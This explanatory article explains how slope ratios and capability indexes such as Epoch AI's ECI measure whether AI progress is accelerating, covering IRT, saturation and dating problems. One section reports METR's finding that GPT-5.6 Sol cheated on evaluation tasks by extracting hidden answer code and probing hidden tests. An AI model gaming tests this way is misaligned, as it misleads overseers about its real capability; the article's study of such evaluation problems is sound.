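# How slope ratios measure whether AI capability gains are accelerating

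## What acceleration between training runs means

Acceleration in artificial intelligence (AI) means a rise in the rate at which AI systems improve. To look for it, companies and outside researchers score each leading system on a common scale and compare how fast the scores have risen recently with how fast they rose earlier. The slope ratio is the rate of gain over the recent period divided by the rate over the earlier one, so a value above 1 means that progress has sped up. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the measure in April 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reported that model's abilities and safety tests, was the first of its system cards to include a slope ratio.

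These systems are mostly large language models, which are programs that produce text and computer code. Their behaviour depends on a huge set of internal numbers, which the developer sets in a training run that can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. During pretraining, the model learns to predict vast amounts of text. During post-training, the developer turns the result into a usable assistant and gives it practice on difficult problems. Researchers measure the size of a run by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

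A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of abilities, so Epoch AI uses a statistical method from educational testing to combine many of them into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic has its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which adds private benchmarks. Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores directly with the public ones.

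A frontier model is one that was among the most capable in existence when its developer released it. Some researchers define the frontier by size instead. In a study of how long training runs last, Epoch AI counted a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by compute when it was published. Size is the wrong test for gains in ability, since a large run can produce a mediocre model. A generation here means the step from one frontier model to the next one that beats it. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, but it does not count as a new generation because it landed on the lower trend that Claude models had followed before Mythos Preview, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* in the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures.

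A rising rate of gain matters mainly because AI systems now help build AI systems. If each model makes its developer better at producing the next, gains could come faster and faster, and the people who build defences against misuse would have less and less time to respond. Anthropic describes this danger as a feedback loop in which AI development accelerates AI development. A slope ratio above 1 does not show that such a loop has started, because more staff or more chips can also raise the rate.

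### Speed and acceleration

Speed is gain per unit of something, such as points per year, and acceleration is an increase in speed. A new model's large lead over its predecessor doesn't by itself show that progress has accelerated, because that also depends on how big the previous step was.

Suppose an index climbs 10 points every year for five years. The models at the end are far better than those at the start, but the slope ratio is 1 because the rate never changed. If the index instead climbs 10 points a year for three years and then 15 points a year for two, the ratio is 1.5. An index that climbs 30 points every year rises faster than either of these, but its ratio is still 1.

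Measuring a speed takes two models, and comparing two speeds takes at least three. With exactly three, the middle model's score is both the end of the early step and the start of the late one. If that score is a little too low, the early gain shrinks and the late gain grows by the same amount, and both changes push the ratio in the same direction.

### What to divide a gain by

Researchers can measure the speed of capability gains per model generation, per unit of calendar time or per unit of training compute. The same models can show acceleration by one measure but not by another.

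Anthropic's recent models are a convenient example. Anthropic published their AECI scores in a chart rather than a table, so the scores below are approximate values that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) took from that chart.

| Model | Release date | AECI | Gain over the previous model | Days since the previous model | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
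| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 145 | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 152 | 7 | 73 | 35 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 161 | 9 | 61 | 54 |

The gain rose from 7 to 9 points per generation, a ratio of 1.29, and from 35 to 54 points per year, a ratio of 1.54. The ratios differ only because the releases came closer together. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview 61 days after Opus 4.6. Dividing 73 by 61 gives 1.20, and 1.29 times 1.20 is about 1.54.

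A developer that releases more often can therefore look very different under the two counts. If a company moves from 8-point steps every six months to 4-point steps every three months, it still gains 16 points a year, but its gain per generation has halved. Epoch AI counted by generation when it compared the benchmark gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and it found dramatic improvements in both steps on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. However, OpenAI also released several stronger models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so one step between whole-numbered names can contain several generations if each model that beats the previous frontier model counts as one.

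In the AECI example, a one-point difference in reading a score off the chart changes the result. Forecasting AI Futures put Opus 4.6 at about 153 on the same chart. With that score, both gains are 8 points, so progress per generation did not accelerate, but progress per year accelerated by a factor of 1.20. Anthropic's own slope ratio is less sensitive to such differences because it fits straight lines through a longer series of models.

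Compute is the hardest of the three to use. Runs grow by multiples rather than by fixed amounts, so the natural unit is a doubling or a tenfold increase. Suppose, for illustration, that Opus 4.6 took twice the compute of Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview took four times the compute of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 would then have gained 7 points in one doubling, and Mythos Preview 9 points in two, or 4.5 points per doubling. The ratio would be 0.64, which indicates a slowdown, even though the same three scores gave 1.29 and 1.54 before.

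Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of roughly 5 per year since 2020. As long as growth stays that steady, compute doubles the same number of times each year, so the slope ratio is the same whether gains are divided by doublings of compute or by time. The two ratios differ when a developer makes a training run much larger or smaller than the trend predicts.

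Each denominator suits a different question. Gain per generation is what a customer notices when switching from one model to the next. Gain per unit of compute comes closest to measuring research skill, because it removes the effect of buying more chips. For safety, I think we should keep measuring gain over calendar time, because laws, safety tests and defences against misuse take months or years to put in place, however many models appear meanwhile.

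OpenAI's safety framework also uses calendar time. Anterola and colleagues quote one of its thresholds, which concerns a "generational model improvement" that takes a fifth of the "wall-clock time" that equal progress took in 2024.

### Release dates in place of training runs

Ideally, a study of acceleration between training runs would date each model by the end of its run. In practice, researchers use release dates because developers rarely publish when a run ended. Anterola and colleagues say the date a model became available inside the company would be better, but they use the release date because the internal date is not always public.

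The internal release date of Mythos Preview is public. Anthropic made an early version available to its own staff on 24 February 2026, 42 days before the announcement. That date does not quite mark the end of training, because the company produced later versions of the model.

A constant delay between internal use and release does not affect the ratio, because it shifts every date equally and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. A delay that varies does distort the result. If Opus 4.6 had spent only 21 days in internal use before its release, the two internal dates would be 40 days apart instead of 61, and the speed of the step to Mythos Preview would be 82 points a year instead of 54. Release timing alone can also lower the ratio. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two weeks later, the same 9-point gain would have been a rate of 44 points a year, and the ratio would have been 1.25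 instead of 1.54. Developers choose release dates for commercial and safety reasons that have little to do with how fast research is going. Anterola and colleagues also point out that a company could hold a model back to stay under a threshold that depends on the release date, and they suggest external audits as the remedy.

Releases and runs do not match one to one either. A developer can pretrain a model once and then release several versions of it, each with further post-training. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that OpenAI did this for more than a year. If the headline is right, OpenAI did not redo pretraining from scratch for GPT-5 or its successors up to GPT-5.4. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), about a month after it had reportedly finished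 pretraining. A trend line drawn through release dates does not distinguish models that came from a new pretraining run from models that came from a few more months of post-training.

Training compute figures are scarcer than dates. Epoch AI found that the developers of several models on its list of the largest had given too little information for a direct estimate. The information that is available is often informal. Willison (2025) passed on a message in which Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Forecasting AI Futures found no reliable estimate for Mythos Preview, only a guess of around 10^27 FLOP that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt based on Anthropic's overall chip supply. Calculating a slope ratio per unit of compute for the three models in the table would require a compute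 figure for each.

A company's total spending is easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Those totals also include spending on experiments and on running models for customers, so they don't show the size of any one training run.

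### A newer model is not always a larger run

If each new model came from a bigger training run than the last, release order could stand in for compute. OpenAI's models roughly fit that pattern for several years. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that earlier GPT releases were about a hundred times larger than their predecessors, and that GPT-5 would have needed some 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend.

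Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably took less compute in its final training run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks such as coding and search. This was possible because new techniques for training models to reason made extra post-training so productive that a developer could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. Before these techniques, until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times more compute on pretraining than on post-training.

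In Epoch AI's illustration, if GPT-4.5 cost about $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training, the new techniques could reach the same overall performance with $20 million in pretraining and the same $2 million in post-training. Epoch AI gives these figures as rough magnitudes because the data are limited and the effect varies by benchmark. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks competition from other developers left too little time for the extra experiments and training data this would have needed.

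GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, but its final training run used less compute, so the gain per doubling of compute is negative, which makes no sense as a speed. Counting the compute used for experiments would probably make it positive. Epoch AI estimates from press projections that OpenAI's annual spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and concludes that GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. The total for the final run also depends on what is counted. A large model can generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the larger one.

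Epoch AI also predicted that the dip would not last and that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's account fits that prediction. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company said the model came from its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing it as the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. But total compute also depends on how fast each chip is and how long the run lasted. The top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5 is also 100,000 chips, of an older type, so the chip count alone does not show how much larger Astra's run was.

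## How benchmark scores become one capability number

A slope ratio needs scores that cover several years of models, but few benchmarks stay useful for that long. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, because the leading models soon score too high for the results to separate them. A benchmark can also be too hard to separate models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each problem. OpenAI's original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The later OpenAI models o1 and o3 would both get nearly every question right on WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test from 2019.

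Researchers also tend to test each model on the benchmarks that are current when it comes out, so a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have no benchmark in common. But researchers have often tested models released in between on both old and new benchmarks, and can use those results to work out how much harder the new ones are.

### Item response theory

Schools face a similar problem when students sit different exams, because 70% on a hard paper can be a better result than 80% on an easy one. Testing specialists handle this with item response theory (IRT), which estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, on one scale. The method treats a question as hard if otherwise strong students get it wrong, and a student as strong if they answer hard questions correctly. Because these estimates depend on each other, the method only works if enough students answer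 overlapping sets of questions.

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind treated AI models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions. Standard IRT uses a pass or fail for each question, but many benchmarks have no public results at that level, so they used each model's average score on the benchmark. This let them include more benchmarks, but it made the weighting somewhat arbitrary. For example, splitting one benchmark at random into two halves would give the same questions twice the weight, because the method would count each half as a separate benchmark.

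The equation they fitted is:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $m$ is a model, $b$ is a benchmark, and $\text{score}(m,b)$ is the share of the benchmark that the model is expected to get right. The model's capability, $C_m$, becomes its index score. The benchmark's difficulty, $D_b$, is on the same scale as capability, and its slope, $\alpha_b$, sets how quickly scores rise as capability rises. The logistic function, $\sigma$, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

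A benchmark's slope, which is unrelated to the slope ratio, determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the public ECI scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 points should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, but it is useful over a narrower range.

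The S-shape is a modelling choice. Ho and colleagues wanted scores to rise roughly in proportion to capability except near 0% and 100%. They also tried a straight line with a cut-off at each end, which fitted the data about equally well.

### A small example

Suppose model A has scores on an easy benchmark and a hard one, and the newer model B has a score only on the hard one.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
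|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 27% |
| Model B | not tested | 73% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, let both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and let the easy one have a difficulty of 0. The gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of the model's right answers to its wrong answers.

Model A's 88% on the easy benchmark gives ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.0, so its capability is 2.0. Its 27% on the hard benchmark gives −1.0, so that benchmark's difficulty is 1.0 above model A's capability, at 3.0. Model B's 73% on the hard benchmark gives +1.0, so its capability is 1.0 above that difficulty, at 4.0. Model B's score on the easy benchmark is missing from the table, but the equation predicts 98%.

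Model B's estimated capability depends on model A's results. If A had scored 20% on the hard benchmark instead of 27%, the benchmark's difficulty would be 3.4 and B's capability would be 4.4, even though B's score was the same. The estimate also depends on the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, its difficulty would be 2.5 and B's capability would be 3.0, half as far above A. Either slope fits the three scores perfectly, so a real analysis needs scores from many models on each benchmark.

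Setting the easy benchmark to 0 was arbitrary, and so was the size of a unit. We could multiply every capability and difficulty by 10, add 110, and divide every slope by 10. Model A would then be at 130 and model B at 150, and the equation would predict the same scores. These choices do not affect a slope ratio either. If a third model followed at 5.0, the gains would be 2.0 and 1.0 on the old scale and 20 and 10 on the new one. Dividing the later gain by the earlier one gives 0.5 on both scales.

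### Fitting many models at once

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 in a complete table. They left out every model with three or fewer scores, because such models do little to link the benchmarks together.

The fit had 253 unknowns: a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, minus two values fixed in advance. No set of values reproduces all 1,324 scores exactly, so a standard least-squares program adjusted all the unknowns together to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. It started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A small penalty on large values discouraged extreme estimates.

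Ho and colleagues fix the otherwise arbitrary scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, as in the example above. On that scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Using a different benchmark as the reference changed the estimates very little.

The equation predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, where it accounts on average for 81% of the variation between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can identify where an image was taken. Ho and colleagues take this pattern as weak evidence that developers concentrate on different skills.

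A single number can't capture such differences, but the argument for using one is that benchmarks mostly agree about which models are better. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a model good at one kind of task is usually good at others too.

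*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an outside rebuild of the index, gives each model four scores instead of one, for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. This version is less stable. Four of its ten runs settled on a different solution, which moved the predicted dates for AI models overtaking groups of humans by a few months to years.

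### Epoch AI's public index

Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with nearly 40 benchmarks (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). By September 2026 it covered 59 benchmarks and 264 models (*Included benchmarks*). Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, mostly older tests, it uses scores that developers reported. Developers can pick results that flatter their models, so Epoch AI limits the bias by relying on the other two sources, which publish results whatever the outcome.

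One of the 32 inputs to the ECI is the time horizon from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take to do it, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Because the ECI includes the time horizon, the two measures are not fully independent evidence about a trend.

Epoch AI adjusts the scores before fitting. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice test with four options gets about 25%, so Epoch AI rescales the scores so that 25% counts as 0. It also corrects for known errors in a benchmark. For example, it estimates a 40% error rate in the original hardest tier of FrontierMath, so the highest possible score is 60% and a raw score of 30% counts as 50%. If a model has several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning effort, Epoch AI takes the best result on each benchmark. A model needs at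 least four adjusted scores between 10% and 90% to enter the fit, and Epoch AI leaves out models from before 2023 because data on them are sparse.

In November 2026, Epoch AI announced that it had replaced least squares with Bayesian statistics, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Least squares finds one best value for each unknown, while the Bayesian fit produces thousands of plausible sets of values. A model's ECI is its average capability across those sets, and its error bar runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, a range Epoch AI calls a 90% credible interval. The new method also makes it easier to compare two models directly, for example by calculating the share of sets in which one is ahead of the other.

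Epoch AI rescales every set of scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Those two models therefore have no error bars, and every other model's error bar shows the uncertainty in its score relative to theirs. A score means nothing by itself, but Epoch AI designed the scale so that, in theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

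The error bars can be wider than the gap between one leading model and the next. The table below shows three models from a list that Epoch AI published before it changed its method.

| Model | Release date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

The interval for o3 lies entirely above the one for o1, but the interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro overlaps both. The gain from o1 to o3 is therefore quite clear, but it is much less certain how much of it came between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and how much between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

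Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so adding new data can change a model's score even if nobody has retested the model. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 scores from before 2023, GPT-5's score fell from 2.65 to 2.61 and GPT-4's rose from 1.60 to 1.62, which shrank the gap between them by about 6%. A slope ratio should take all its scores from the same fit, because mixing old and new versions of an index can create or hide a change in the rate of progress.

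### Anthropic's version

Anthropic built the AECI from Epoch AI's code before Epoch AI changed its published method, so the AECI probably used least squares at first. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* still uses least squares to score single fields such as mathematics.

The AECI draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Anthropic fitted the internal and external results together in one table so that every benchmark shares one difficulty scale. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the two sets of results. In the worked example, model A's score on the hard benchmark was the only link between the two models, so changing that score also changed model B's capability number. Anthropic has more than one linking score, but still few, which is why the company warns against comparing the two indexes. The small overlap probably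 matters less for Anthropic's own slope ratio, which uses only Claude models, since those have presumably been tested on many of the same internal benchmarks.

Anthropic also treats each setting of a model as a separate model and keeps only the highest-scoring one for the trend. For instance, a model run with step-by-step reasoning before the answer counts separately from the same model run without it. In the public index, by contrast, a model's results on different benchmarks can come from different settings.

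Anthropic's description of the AECI does not mention an anchor. If Anthropic kept the one in Epoch AI's code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the AECI too, but as shown above, the choice of anchor does not affect a slope ratio. The AECI also comes from a joint fit, so old scores can change whenever Anthropic refits it with new models or benchmarks.

Anthropic computed its error bars by repeating the fit 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. These bars measure how much a score depends on which benchmarks are included. Epoch AI's bars mainly reflect noise in the scores, so the widths of the two are not comparable.

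Anthropic's error bars probably understate the effect of benchmark choice. Two random 80% subsets share about four fifths of their benchmarks, so they tend to give similar results. For a simple average of independent benchmarks, results vary about half as much between 80% subsets as they would between completely new sets of the same size. An IRT fit is not a simple average, but a similar effect should apply.

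Outsiders can't check the AECI directly because most of its benchmarks are private. The public index is little help for Mythos Preview because Epoch AI has given an early version of the model a cybersecurity score but not a general ECI.

### How much the choice of benchmarks matters

Anthropic calls benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could raise or lower the AECI score of Mythos Preview. It used the benchmarks it regularly tracks and acknowledges that this is a form of selection. As in Ho and colleagues' method, if several of Anthropic's hundreds of benchmarks test nearly the same skill, that skill counts several times.

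Ho and colleagues measured how much the trend in public data depends on which benchmarks are included. They dropped some benchmarks at random, refitted the equation, and calculated how fast capability rose per year, repeating this 100 times. With all the benchmarks, the leading models gained 0.55 units a year. Across the random selections, the median was 0.54, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The choice of benchmarks could therefore make progress look about a fifth slower or a sixth faster, but the upward trend does not depend on a few particular benchmarks.

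The choice of years mattered at least as much. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42 units a year, just below that range.

They also looked for signs that developers train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would inflate the scores. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had ever published a result on it, and compared nine such benchmarks with ten others, all from 2024 or later. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year of progress. However, random splits of the benchmarks produced a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time, so the result could easily be chance. The test is also weak because publishing a score does not prove that a developer trained for the benchmark, and an analysis of only 19 benchmarks could miss a modest effect.

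All of these checks concern the level of the scores or the average rate of progress over the whole period. A slope ratio compares two parts of the period and is more sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. If a company adds many new benchmarks in a field where its latest models are strong, the late slope can rise while the early slope barely changes. Anthropic tested its own ratio for this by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It reports that the ratio was relatively stable but does not give the range of values.

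## Benchmark saturation and the choice of scale

Anthropic found that most benchmarks in the AECI had a difficulty below Mythos Preview's capability and that only a few lay close to it. The company attributes the model's large error bars to this shortage and describes the supply of benchmarks at the frontier as a bottleneck. The ECI, which Epoch AI advertised at launch as "saturation-proof", avoids saturation only as long as someone keeps building harder benchmarks.

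### Why easy benchmarks add little information

In IRT, the information in a result is the amount it adds to the precision of an ability estimate. Error bars shrink with the square root of the total information, so halving an error bar takes four times as much. For a single pass-or-fail question in the two-parameter model, in which each question has a difficulty and a slope, the information is:

$$I = \alpha^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

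Here $\alpha$ is the question's slope and $p$ is the chance that the model answers correctly. The product $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and 0.029 when $p$ is 97%, so the same question gives about one-ninth as much information about a model at 97%.

Scores near the top of a benchmark measure capability less precisely because they change less as capability rises. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, one extra ECI point raises the expected score by about 5 percentage points at 50% but by only 0.6 at 97%. Chance also moves scores less near the top, which partly offsets this. On a test of 100 pass-or-fail questions, it typically moves a 50% score by 5 points and a 97% score by 1.7. Sensitivity falls by a factor of almost nine and noise by a factor of three, so the error bar on the ECI estimate is about three times as wide at 97%.

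The ninefold figure does not apply to the version that Ho and colleagues fitted, which used plain least squares on average scores and so treated scores of 97% and 50% as equally noisy. Under that assumption, information falls with the square of $p(1-p)$, and a benchmark at 97% has about 74 times less influence on a model's estimated capability than one at 50%. Epoch AI's newer Bayesian method assumes that noise shrinks towards 0% and 100%, in proportion to the square root of $p(1-p)$, so the ninefold rule roughly holds there. If Anthropic kept the least-squares fit for the AECI, its many easy benchmarks did little more than set a minimum for Mythos Preview's score.

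The same gain in score also represents a much larger gain in capability near the top of a benchmark. By the ECI equation, going from 49% to 51% on ARC-AGI is worth 0.4 ECI points, while going from 97% to 99% is worth 5.3. Near the top, wrong answer keys for two questions in a hundred can therefore shift the capability estimate by 5.3 points.

Anthropic no longer reports tasks scored between 0 and 1 in its evaluation of AI research skills, because they do not distinguish between recent generations of its models.

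### How saturation distorts a trend

A ceiling can make steady progress look like a slowdown. By the same equation, models at 150, 160 and 170 on the ECI should score 72%, 96% and 99% on ARC-AGI. The two gains in capability are equal, but the score rises by 24 percentage points and then by 3.

The logistic curve is meant to correct for saturation, but it does so only if the benchmark's true maximum is known. Suppose 3% of ARC-AGI's questions had wrong answer keys, so that even a perfect model scored 97%, and nobody corrected for this. Models with true scores of 160, 170 and 180 on the capability index would then be estimated at about 157, 161 and 162. Other benchmarks in the index would correct some of this error, but when most of them have saturated too, a real acceleration can disappear from the index.

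Adding harder benchmarks late can push the rate in either direction. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them and most scores sit on the flat lower part of the curve. A model that suddenly does well on such a benchmark will probably get too high a capability score at first, which inflates the late slope until more results lower the estimated difficulty.

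An error in a new benchmark's estimated slope also changes the slope ratio. In the last section's example, doubling the hard benchmark's slope halved the gap between the two models. If the late segment of a trend depends on new benchmarks and the fit estimates their slopes at half the true values, recent gains look twice as large as they are, and a slope ratio of 1 becomes 2. Estimates at twice the true values would turn the same ratio into 0.5.

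The new benchmarks can also favour the skills of the new models. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) suggests that this happened in 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models and, at about the same time, researchers published many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis reran Epoch AI's published code and found that the slopes of benchmarks from 2024 onwards were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, or about twice as steep without the fit's penalty on large values.

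This pattern could come from a shift in what the index measures, or from benchmarks becoming more discriminating while the fit still measured the models correctly. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Refitting the index on only the older or only the newer benchmarks would be a more direct test, but Lewis did not run it because the sparser data could hide an acceleration even if it were real.

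### FrontierMath Tier 4

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest tier, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the later score to 98% and says that the model "saturates" the tier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes the original set as 50 research-level problems, some of which can take experts weeks. Epoch AI published two as samples and scored models on the other 48.

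Epoch AI changed the problems in between. In January 2026 it found faults in two of them and regraded some earlier answers (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). A wider audit then fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems (Backlist, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). The corrected version came out on 12 June 2026 with 43 problems in Tier 4, two of them public (systems-analysis.ru).

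The table gives the published scores, and its last column adjusts for the errors. Epoch AI treats 60% as the highest possible score on the original set, so that column divides the original set's scores by 0.6.

| Model | Problem set | Published score | Adjusted for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | Original | about 5% | about 8% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | 63% |
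| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The adjustment reduces the apparent acceleration. The logistic curve measures a step by the change in the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. With the published scores, the step from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro is 1.41 units and the step from GPT-5.4 Pro to Astra is 4.20, or 3.0 times as large. With the adjusted scores, the steps are 1.83 and 3.16, so the second is only 1.7 times as large. Neither ratio accounts for the time between models, and both rest on the assumption that the corrected problems are about as hard as the sound problems in the old set.

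A single problem can also change the result. Astra's score of 97.6% is consistent with 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems. With 39 correct answers, its last step would have been 1.3 times as large as the one before, instead of 1.7 times.

Results on so few problems are noisy even when scores are in the middle of the range. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the original scoring set. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI held back, and that the difference was not statistically significant.

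*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a harder test of 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra scored 3%. Since $p(1-p)$ is the same at 3% and 97%, this test is about as uninformative for Astra as Tier 4. From the two scores, we can tell only that Astra's ability lies somewhere between the two sets of problems.

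### GPT-5.6 Sol

A test can also become unreliable near its upper end because of how the evaluator scores a few runs. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

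METR calculated the time horizon at a 50% success rate in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

According to Transformer, the first figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview. The last figure is 24 times larger, or about 4.6 doublings. At the launch-time rate of roughly 5 ECI points per doubling, that is about 23 points, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Any of the three figures could be used as the last point in a trend, and the slope ratio would then depend almost entirely on the scoring rule.

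Discarding the doubtful runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most useful for placing the model on the scale. The discarded runs may also come mostly from tasks the model could not solve, because a model that cannot solve a task may cheat instead of failing honestly. That would make the middle figure too high.

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable for judging the model's risk, but a conclusion that assumes the trend has continued cannot help detect acceleration. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

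### Straight and curved scales

Even with perfect measurements, an analyst would still have to choose a scale. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and its five models score 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 on the index. The table shows the models on three scales, with the third model as the breakpoint.

| Scale | Scores | Early gain | Late gain | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original index | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
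| Twice the score plus 100 | 100, 120, 140, 160, 180 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 2 raised to (score/10) | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 3 | 12 | 4 |

Stretching the index evenly or shifting it leaves the ratio at 1, as in the last section. A curved rescaling, which stretches the top of the scale more than the bottom, keeps the models in the same order but makes steady progress look like a fourfold acceleration. A gentler curve, 2 raised to (score/20), gives a ratio of 2.

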